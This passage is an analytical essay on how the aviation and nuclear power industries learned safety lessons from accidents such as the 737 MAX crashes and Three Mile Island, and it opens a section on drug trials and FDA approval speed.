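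Allianz reports that design failures destroyed four of the 21 Comet 1s. A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, and later manufacturers adopted full-scale fatigue testing. The lesson lasted because it concerned how metal behaves, which does not change with the aircraft, but it did not protect passengers from other faults. The Boeing 707, also introduced in 1958, had nine fatal accidents in its first five years. Weener (1992), Boeing's head of safety engineering, explains in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that early jets landed faster than propeller aircraft, needed longer runways and were less forgiving to fly.

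The Boeing 727 entered service in February 1964. Between August 1965 and February 1966, four 727s crashed while approaching to land, killing 264 people. The 727's large flaps let it descend much more steeply than earlier jets, and its engines took several seconds to regain full power. In the crash at Salt Lake City, the captain let the aircraft sink at about three times the recommended rate and tried too late to recover.

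Airlines responded by changing how they trained pilots to fly the approach, and the 727 stayed in service with the same wing. By 2013 airlines had lost 1.22 Boeing 727s per million departures, compared with 8.83 for the 707 and its smaller version, the 720. Investigators never established why two of the four aircraft crashed, so training may be only part of the reason for the 727's better record. Still, pilots had brought habits from older aircraft that were dangerous in the 727, so experience with one generation of aircraft can do harm in the next if nobody explains what has changed.

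### Confusion in automated cockpits

The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, entered service in April 1988. By the end of 1993, A320s had crashed at Habsheim, Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw. Most of the problems arose because pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing, or because the automation followed its rules in a situation its designers had not foreseen, and few involved broken parts.

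A320 pilots used the same knob to set a descent angle or a vertical speed, depending on the selected mode, and three crews confused the two between 1988 and 1992. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces a list of cases compiled by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In July 1988 a crew approaching Gatwick intended a three-degree descent but had the aircraft in vertical-speed mode, and almost landed three miles short. In June 1990 a pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew noticed in time. In January 1992 a crew near Strasbourg apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees and flew into a mountain, killing 87 people.

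Airbus then changed the selector to make the error less likely. Its chief engineer, Bernard Ziegler, told the journalist David Learmount of *Flight International* that the selector was not the main problem, because the pilots had concentrated on their sideways course and neglected their height. The selector and the pilots' neglect of height may both have contributed, since the two near misses had shown that competent crews could make the error. A ground-proximity alarm might have saved the third crew, but the airline had not fitted one.

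At Warsaw, an A320 landed fast on a wet runway with a tailwind. The pilot selected reverse thrust and the panels that reduce lift, but the automation delayed both because it had not detected that the aircraft was on the ground. Airbus had designed it this way to stop pilots from using either in the air. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

A safety requirement also contributed to a much deadlier crash. On the Airbus A310 and A300-600, both third-generation aircraft, pilots could normally override the autopilot by pushing or pulling the control column. European regulators required this override to be disabled during an automatic landing or a go-around (an abandoned landing), to prevent pilots from disconnecting the autopilot by accident. If a pilot pushed the nose down in go-around mode, the autopilot moved the tail to push it back up. In February 1991 an A310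 near Moscow pitched violently up and down before its crew regained control.

Late in 1993, after two such incidents, regulators relaxed the requirement and Airbus offered new software. French regulators gave their airlines two years to install it. China Airlines had not installed it by April 1994, when the crew of one of its A300-600s unknowingly selected go-around mode at Nagoya. They fought the autopilot until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Learmount reports that the new software would have prevented the crash. After an A310 stalled near Paris that September, the FAA gave American operators 60 days to install the software.

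The older A300 had also made a "whoop-whoop" sound when this part of the tail moved. The newer models lacked this useful feature because, according to Ziegler, the British regulator had ordered Airbus to remove it.

The FAA's human-factors team published a broad review of such problems in 1996. According to Gawron, it found incorrect settings in 28% of the accident and incident reports, improper use of systems in 15% and confusion about the mode in 6%. The team warned that the last figure might be too low, because pilots can't report confusion they never noticed. The review came eight years after the A320 entered service and sixteen after the first glass cockpits. But slow learning can be worthwhile when a design lasts for decades. Airlines still fly the A320 and its descendants, so most of the flights that could benefit from the review were still to come when it was published.

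Testing before release was unlikely to find all these faults. *Advanced Automated Glass Cockpit Certification* (Amalberti and Wilbaux, 1994), written for the French regulator, reported that pilots' skill in a glass cockpit keeps changing for about 800 flight hours, almost twice as long as in an older cockpit. Most official test pilots had flown the new aircraft for less than 200 hours, so they could find beginners' mistakes but not the mistakes of pilots who knew the system well enough to take shortcuts.

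### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined what happened when the same kind of technology reached light aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* summarises the study. The NTSB compared 5,516 aircraft that had glass cockpits with 2,848 similar ones that had conventional instruments, all built between 2002 and 2006. The two groups together had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, 62 of them fatal.

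Overall accident rates for 2006 and 2007 were about the same in both groups, but accidents in the glass-cockpit group were about twice as likely to kill someone and about twice as likely to involve hitting terrain (16% against 8%). This is weak evidence that the screens themselves made flying more dangerous, because fatal accidents were few, the NTSB had flight hours for only two years, and owners may have used the two kinds of aircraft differently. Fatal accident rates were equally low on training flights and differed only on personal and business trips. Pilots who crashed with glass cockpits were older and better qualified on average, so general inexperience is an unlikely explanation, though they may have been new to the displays.

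The study gives stronger evidence that knowledge of the old instruments did not fully carry over. In a conventional cockpit, a blockage in the tube that measures air pressure ahead of the aircraft disables only the airspeed reading. In one glass-cockpit accident, the pilot also lost altitude and rate of climb, and saw only that a computer had failed. Manufacturers could also update a display's software and change how it worked after a pilot had learned to use it. The FAA did not require training on particular displays, and its knowledge test had no questions about them. Airline pilots, by contrast, must train in a simulator for each type of aircraft they fly.

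### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a more recent case of a hidden fault in an aircraft that pilots thought they knew. To compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. Because the 737 sits low, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines produced extra lift that made the nose rise too easily.

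Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first intended it only for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It needed a second measurement to confirm that the aircraft was turning or pulling up sharply, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilot had corrected it. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing already had a safer arrangement on its KC-46 military tanker, where a similar system compared two sensors.

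Most airlines wanted pilots who were qualified on the previous 737 to switch without time in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and officials responsible for training did not know how much stronger the system had become. Pilots took a computer course of an hour or two that did not mention MCAS. Boeing assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise the tail moving by itself as a familiar fault and respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

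The first MAX entered service in May 2017. On 28 October 2018 a wrongly calibrated sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. They did not mention cutting the power in their written report. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, tried for several minutes to counter MCAS and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

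On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this failure to their manuals. The instructions told pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. In December the FAA estimated that, without a permanent fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The estimate assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

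Spreading 15 crashes over decades made the immediate danger look small. A simpler calculation would have been more worrying. The fleet had suffered one fatal crash in about 525 days. At that average rate, the chance of another within the next 132 days would be about 22%, and the fleet's growth would push it higher. The new instructions should have lowered the risk, but nobody knew by how much.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The crew did cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

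By then the MAX had made fewer than a million flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the previous generation of 737 a rate of 0.08 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures. At that rate, the chance of two or more such crashes in a million flights is about 0.3%, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. From then until the end of 2025, the MAX made more than six million departures without a fatal crash. That record is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 fatal crashes per million departures, so it is too early to say whether the MAX is as safe as its predecessor.

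Grounding the MAX after the first crash would have prevented the second. Boeing and the FAA identified the faulty system within days, but they chose a temporary remedy that relied on the same assumption about pilots as the original design. The MAX's similarity to the older 737 added to the danger, because nearly everything pilots knew about the older aircraft still applied and they had little reason to suspect that something important did not.

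### How lessons spread

Aviation's advantage is that one airline's accident can change what every airline does. Some emergencies may be too rare for any pilot to learn about from personal experience. Weener gives the example of deciding at the last moment whether to abandon a take-off, which happens about once in 300,000 departures. A long-haul pilot who makes eight flights a month would face it once in 3,000 years. The decision had been wrong in about two-thirds of 67 accidents that followed abandoned take-offs. Pilots can practise this decision only because investigators have studied other people's accidents and training staff have recreated them in simulators.

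An annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the countries where the aircraft was designed or its operator is based can take part. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the FAA, so its investigators can criticise the regulator.

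Investigators can blame the pilot too quickly. After an airliner hit a mountain near Albuquerque in 1955, the government board that investigated accidents at the time concluded that the crew had deliberately taken a shortcut. Other pilots pointed to a known fault in the compass. According to a book review published by the Flight Safety Foundation, the board withdrew the word "intentional" in 1957 and in 1960 gave the cause of the deviation as "reasons unknown". Over three decades of jet travel, authorities named the crew as the main cause of 70 to 77% of the accidents that destroyed aircraft. Weener objected that naming the crew hid what had gone wrong earlier, before only the crew could have prevented the crash.

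Confidential reporting spreads lessons from near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly missed a hill. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing 92 people. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Crews and controllers can report their own mistakes to it without the regulator learning who they are. Recorders on aircraft can also reveal errors that nobody reports. One airline found 265 badly controlled approaches in data from 2,100 flights.

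Binding orders then make companies act. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The head of the FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the doors instead of issuing an *airworthiness directive*, an order that makes it illegal to fly an aircraft without the required change. In March 1974 a door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the changes, and 346 people died near Paris. Airlines also often don't buy voluntary improvements. Airbus once asked pilots which changes they wanted most and offered them as a package, but Ziegler said very few airlines bought it.

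By contrast, the FAA ordered American airlines to install ground-proximity alarms in 1975. Their jets had been flying into terrain several times a year, and according to Weener these crashes then stopped for years. The alarm worked on old and new aircraft alike, so the lesson did not depend on a particular generation. Pilots ignored some early alarms because so many were false, and manufacturers had to improve the alarms. Airbus reports that the rate of such accidents was 87% lower in the third generation of jets than in the second, and credits better navigation displays and improved alarms.

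### Fewer accidents and late reports

In 2025 airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board. Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. Boeing, which counts only large Western-built jets, finds that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the decade before, while departures rose by 22%.

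But IATA complains that countries met the Chicago Convention's reporting requirements for only 63% of accidents between 2019 and 2023. At the recent average of about 44 accidents a year, that would leave roughly 16 a year without a proper report. Some countries publish late and others do not publish at all, so a company elsewhere may never learn of a fault it could fix.

*The Safety Paradox*, by IATA's safety director (Searle, 2026), suggests that many countries have lost the ability to investigate accidents because accidents have become so rare. There was one for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. Lack of practice may be part of the problem, but it doesn't fit the regional figures well. Africa had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights, and completed only 19% of its reports. North Asia had one of the lowest rates and completed 67%. Money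 and trained investigators probably matter more. If so, it may help to let a country hand an investigation to a neighbour or a regional body, as Searle also proposes. IATA has begun collecting safety recommendations from accident reports in a single database.

### Aviation in four figures

| Measure | Aviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation interval** | 8 to 16 years | Airbus's generations began in 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988, with none since |
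| **First use to first clear warning** | 2 to 20 months | A320: 2 months; 737 MAX: 17; Boeing 727: 18; Comet: 20 |
| **Warning to fix in general use** | About 2 to 5 years | 737 MAX: 2 years in the United States; Comet and A310 autopilot: nearly 5 |
| **Worst single failure** | 583 deaths | Two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977 |

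## Nuclear power: what happened when reactors grew faster than experience

Airlines make thousands of flights with a new aircraft in its first years, so they often discover serious faults quickly. Nuclear engineers could not learn this way in the 1960s, because American power companies ordered dozens of large reactors before any of them had run. The first commercial reactors in the United States had worked fairly well, but they produced about 200 megawatts of electricity or less. Within a few years, manufacturers were selling designs of 500, then 800, then 1,000 megawatts.

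### The rush to order

Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, traces the rush to build reactors to a 1963 contract in which General Electric agreed to build the entire 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. People called such deals *turnkey* contracts because, in theory, the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could compete with coal. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. Together they sold about a dozen plants on these terms, lost hundreds of millions of dollars and stopped making the offers in 1966.

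By then the low prices had helped persuade other companies to order reactors without a fixed price. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the country's largest power companies, had pointed out that General Electric was extrapolating its costs because it had no experience of building such a plant. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian later built their book *Light Water* (1978) around the argument that manufacturers, power companies and officials had treated hopeful cost forecasts as established facts.

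Manufacturers called their method *design by extrapolation*. They calculated how to enlarge the parts of a small plant, using stronger materials and wide margins of error, without waiting to see how the previous size performed. They had done this with coal-fired plants since the early 1950s, apparently with success. By the late 1960s the largest coal-fired plants were proving less reliable than the old ones, but power companies had already ordered dozens of large reactors.

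The table compares reactor orders with the number of commercial reactors in service at the end of each year. The order figures come from Walker's history, and the in-service figures come from Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978).

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all new generating capacity ordered | Reactors in service | Their total capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
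| 1965 | 7 | 17% | 9 | 902 |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% | 10 | 992 |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% | 9 | 1,004 |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% | 10 | 2,007 |

By the end of 1967, these reactors and their predecessors had accumulated fewer than 50 reactor-years of commercial service. Even at an unacceptable rate of one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no meltdown by then would have been about 95%.

Oyster Creek started commercial operation in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In those six years, the government issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, estimate that companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, equivalent to 70 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, before the first full-scale plants of the two main types came online.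 About half of the companies that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, which limited how much they could learn from their own experience.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could not keep up with its caseload. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970 while their caseload grew by about 600%, which left almost five times as much work per person. This fits Montgomery and Quirk's figures, which show the number of reactors awaiting permits, under construction or in testing rising from 12 to 85 over the same period. The average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months, and power companies complained bitterly.

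### Why size changed the safety problem

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods into the core, which holds the fuel. But radioactive material in the core continues to decay and give off heat. This *decay heat* starts at about 7% of the reactor's previous heat output. A plant that supplies 200 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 600 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat starts at about 40 megawatts, compared with about 200 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt plant. Decay heat falls quickly, but it can melt the core if nothing carries it away.

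If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps should flood the core. If they fail, the fuel may melt and burn through the steel vessel that holds it. The last barrier is the *containment building*, a sealed structure of steel and concrete around the reactor. Engineers were confident that this building would hold back the radioactive material from the early, small reactors even after a meltdown.

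They became less confident as reactors grew. A core with five times the volume but the same shape has only about three times the surface through which heat can escape. Manufacturers also had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be heading towards China. The fuel might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release gases that would explode and break the building open.

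The AEC's committee of outside experts warned of the danger, and in 1966 the agency set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety specialist. In its October 1967 report, the task force judged a meltdown unlikely but accepted that the containment building might not survive one. By then, companies had ordered most of that year's 31 reactors.

This removed a layer of protection that regulators had treated as independent. Suppose emergency cooling fails in one pipe break out of 100, and containment fails in one meltdown out of 100. Then one pipe break in 10,000 leads to a large release of radioactivity. If containment fails in every meltdown, one pipe break in 100 does. The safety of large reactors now depended mainly on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

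### The cooling tests

The AEC had planned to test it by having researchers in Idaho build a reactor called LOFT and deliberately let its cooling water escape. In 1963 the agency hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965, but weak management, design changes and lack of money delayed the project. The AEC also moved funds from safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. Researchers did not run the first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in LOFT until December 1978, when orders for new reactors were coming to an end.

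Researchers preparing for LOFT had already found a problem with emergency cooling in a smaller experiment. In late 1970 and early 1971, they heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

Engineers had not expected the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations they relied on to predict how real plants would behave. The result did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, because the simulated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the water flowed through differently shaped channels.

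The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly and withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, so some plants would have to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The agency then held public hearings, which took up 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes, such as lowering the maximum temperature that the fuel's metal casing could reach in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

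This fault was relatively easy to handle even when discovered late, because owners could meet the rules partly by running their reactors at lower power. Enlarging the containment buildings of dozens of half-built plants would have been far harder. When LOFT finally ran, its core stayed cooler than engineers had predicted. This suggests that the safety margins had been adequate for that kind of accident, although nobody could have known that when companies ordered the reactors.

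### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In January 1975 a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulating reactors. Two months later, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The plant had backup systems, but some of their cables ran close together, so one fire could damage several systems at once.

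This fault had little to do with reactor size, since a small reactor with the same wiring would have had it too. But about 50 other commercial reactors were already in service, and changing their wiring was much harder than changing a design on paper. The NRC did not issue a detailed fire rule until 1980.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 happened in a reactor of about 900 megawatts that had been in commercial service for three months. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The instruments did not make this clear, and one showed a high water level, so the operators thought the system had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

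Regulators had spent years preparing for a large pipe to break suddenly. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, and the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators turned it down. The containment building that had worried engineers in 1967 worked. The reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. The American Nuclear Society's *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* (2014) notes that the melted fuel never left the steel vessel. Careful studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people had left their homes, and the reactor never ran again.

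Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too, the operators saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed a second valve. The reactor produced little decay heat and suffered no damage because it had been running at only 9% of full power, whereas the one at Three Mile Island was close to full power.

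In February 1978, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the core might well have been damaged if the Ohio reactor had been at full power. He wanted the company to tell operators not to reduce emergency cooling too soon, but it still had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) reports that the presidential commission on the accident found 11 other failures of this kind of valve, but nobody had shared that experience across the industry.

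A letter to a handful of plants might have prevented the accident, and it would have required no new science and very little money. Fast growth does not fully explain why no one sent the letter, but it made sharing lessons between companies more important. A company with one new reactor could not expect to see a rare malfunction at its own plant before that malfunction became dangerous.

The accident also raised doubts about official estimates of the risk of a meltdown. In 1975 a large government study led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had put the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was only about 2%. One accident cannot disprove the estimate, for the reasons Weinberg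 gave, but it made a higher rate more plausible. The study had also found that small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, so this type of accident was more predictable than the rules reflected.

### Learning after the orders stopped

Within weeks of the accident, power companies decided to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share what went wrong. By the end of 1980, every American company running or building a reactor had joined. INPO's staff visited plants, assessed training programmes and circulated reports of malfunctions. INPO kept its ratings of individual plants private, but insurers used them to set premiums and charged more for plants with poor ratings.

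Training changed most. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. Training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of operating reactors grew by two-thirds. The new reactors still coming into service were mostly designs from the early 1970s. Operating experience was therefore growing quickly while the technology changed slowly, so a lesson from one year was likely to still apply the next.

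In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied unplanned outages at 47 reactors that had entered service before 1976. Most such outages begin with a sudden automatic shutdown after equipment fails or someone makes a mistake. These shutdowns put severe stress on a plant and depend on safety systems that can also fail. The researchers estimated the risk of an outage while a reactor was running, allowing for the time since its last refuelling and the length of its last stop.

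| Period | Average risk, with 1976–79 as 1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–85 | 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.56 |

The risk almost halved, and most of the fall came after 1985. David and colleagues argue that ordinary learning would have lowered the risk mostly before then, because reactors usually improve most in their first decade. The delay fits reforms that took years, such as redesigning control rooms and retraining staff. The riskiest plants also improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

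Some of that difference could be chance, because plants with an unusually bad few years tend to do better later. David and colleagues reply that the best plants did not get correspondingly worse, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it. A bigger difficulty is that every American reactor went through the reforms at about the same time, so there is no unreformed group to compare them with. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent tightening of regulation. The outage figures cannot separate the effect of INPO from that of a stricter NRC.

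Before the accident, the ten listed reactors with the highest risk of an outage had an average capacity of about 970 megawatts, and the ten with the lowest had about 640. This is some evidence that size raised the risk, but the larger reactors were also newer on average, so their owners had less practice with them. Large reactors could still improve. By 1986–91, the risk at Cook 1, a reactor of almost 1,100 megawatts in Michigan, had fallen by more than 70%.

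Outages are an imperfect measure of safety. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the site's other reactor had the lowest risk of unplanned outages of all 47, even though its relief valve had the same problem. Counting ordinary breakdowns would never have revealed that fault. Still, the improvement continued. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the average number of unplanned shutdowns fell almost tenfold between 1985 and 2007, and that reactors also needed their safety systems about a tenth as often.

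### Was inexperience really the problem?

Many people in the industry blamed regulators and protesters for its troubles, and Montgomery and Quirk's history partly supports them. Reactors that came into service around 1970 had reported costs of about $150 per kilowatt of capacity, and by 1976 the figure had risen to $560. General prices rose by only 67% between 1968 and 1976. The early figures are too low because manufacturers were absorbing losses on the turnkey plants, but costs rose much faster than inflation even if those years are excluded.

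Before 1970, in their account, the main cause was bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and regulators. After 1970, it was changes to licensing that opponents of nuclear power had brought about, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. For example, a 1971 court ruling that had nothing to do with operating experience required the AEC to examine the environmental effects of new plants much more thoroughly.

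Yet inexperience and regulation are hard to separate. Some of the stricter standards responded to problems that engineers had discovered late, such as doubts about emergency cooling, and bottlenecks are to be expected when orders rise from seven to 31 in two years. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "reverse learning curve", in which plants became more expensive as the industry built more of them. Longer construction times were the direct cause, but the data do not show how much each underlying cause contributed. A government analysis they cite found that larger reactors would have cost less per unit of capacity than smaller ones if they had taken no longer to build, but they took so much longer that they cost more.

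Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, says that the accident did not end the boom either, and that the industry was already facing major challenges. Cancellations exceeded new orders in 1975 and 1976, as costs rose and demand for electricity weakened. Regulation and cost therefore explain the collapse in orders better than any accident does. They do much less to explain the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators lacked a warning that the manufacturer already had.

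### France's standard reactors

France also built quickly, but it repeated a few similar designs. In 1974, after the oil crisis, its government approved 13 reactors of about 900 megawatts, three years before the first French reactor of that type produced power. One state company, EDF, ordered and ran them all, and one manufacturer, Framatome, supplied them under a licence from Westinghouse. France eventually built 58 similar reactors in three main sizes. Costs rose there too, though much less than in the United States, and none of the 58 has had a meltdown.

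This suggests that ordering reactors ahead of experience is less dangerous when their designs are alike and one operator can apply a lesson to all of them. But France started later and could draw on American experience, and opponents of nuclear power there had fewer opportunities to delay a plant in court. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference came from standardisation.

Standardisation also means that many reactors can share the same fault. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one of its newest reactors. It then checked others with similar pipes and had to shut down about a dozen for inspection or repair, and in 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in about 30 years. An American company with a one-of-a-kind plant would not have faced so many repairs at once, but it would also have had fewer reactors in which to find the problem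 before it became serious.

### Lessons that did not cross borders

Even after INPO was founded, lessons spread slowly between countries. In 1991 EDF found a leak caused by cracks in the lid of a reactor vessel at its Bugey plant, and then began replacing the lids across its fleet. American owners mostly relied on inspections. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that coolant leaking from similar cracks had corroded a hole almost all the way through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

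The worst nuclear accident also came after warnings. The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had a design fault that could make power rise when operators inserted the control rods to shut them down. Blandford and May report that events at Leningrad in 1975 and at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 had pointed to problems with this type of reactor. The authorities largely ignored these warnings. In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl lost control of a reactor during a test, and it exploded. It had no full containment building, so the radioactive material spread across much of Europe.

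Plant operators then set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international version of INPO, but it had little power to make members act. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Le Blayais plant in France, and in 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power equipment at Fukushima in Japan. Engineers had considered the possibility of such a wave and dismissed it. The control rods worked, but without power the operators could not remove the decay heat, and three cores melted.

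### Faster licensing again

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The order also called for a quicker approval route for designs that the energy or defence departments had already tested. A separate order set a goal of starting up at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026.

Eighteen months is close to the average wait for a construction permit in 1970, which companies then considered far too long. The AEC lacked the staff to meet such a deadline, but if the NRC has enough, a deadline need not make reactors less safe. Safety depends more on how many reactors companies build before the first has run for a few years. Many of the new designs are small and produce less decay heat, which reverses the growth in reactor size that caused so much trouble in the 1960s. But some use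 liquid sodium, gas or molten salt for cooling, and much of what American operators have learned since 1979 is about water-cooled reactors. The test reactors could supply some of the missing experience if companies wait for the results before building many copies.

### Nuclear power in four figures

| Measure | Nuclear power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation interval** | About 10 years, then 27 | First commercial plants around 1960, full-scale ones in 1969, the next generation in Japan in 1996; during the boom, the largest size on order doubled in about 3 years |
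| **First use to first clear warning** | About 1 to 4 years | Browns Ferry fire: about 1 year after the plant's first reactor entered service; stuck valve: 4 years from the first large Babcock & Wilcox reactor to Davis-Besse |
| **Warning to fix in general use** | About 1.5 to 12 years | New instructions on emergency cooling: 18 months, and only after Three Mile Island; better training and maintenance: 7 to 12 years after it |
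| **Worst single failure** | About 30 deaths within months, and perhaps 4,000 in the long run | Chernobyl, 1986; the larger figure is a United Nations-backed estimate for the most exposed groups |

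## Medicines: does faster approval let more harm through?

Unlike the reactor makers of the 1960s, a drug company has to test a new product before selling it. It tests the medicine on people, and a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made these decisions much faster since 1992, so researchers can look for signs that faster approval let more harm through.

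### What trials miss

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. They give it to a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, then hundreds or thousands more in trials that compare it with a placebo or an older treatment. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the regulator can add warnings or press the company to stop selling the drug.

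Trials reveal common side effects but usually miss rare ones. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug that causes liver failure in one user in 10,000. The chance that the trial shows even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

If a drug causes a side effect in one in 10,000 users, about 30,000 people would have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case might have another cause. If two million people then use the drug, it will cause about 200 cases.

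Many trials are much smaller. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* cites Yale research that found most of the main trials behind approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* points out that companies also choose trial patients selectively, so the companies may miss interactions with other medicines.

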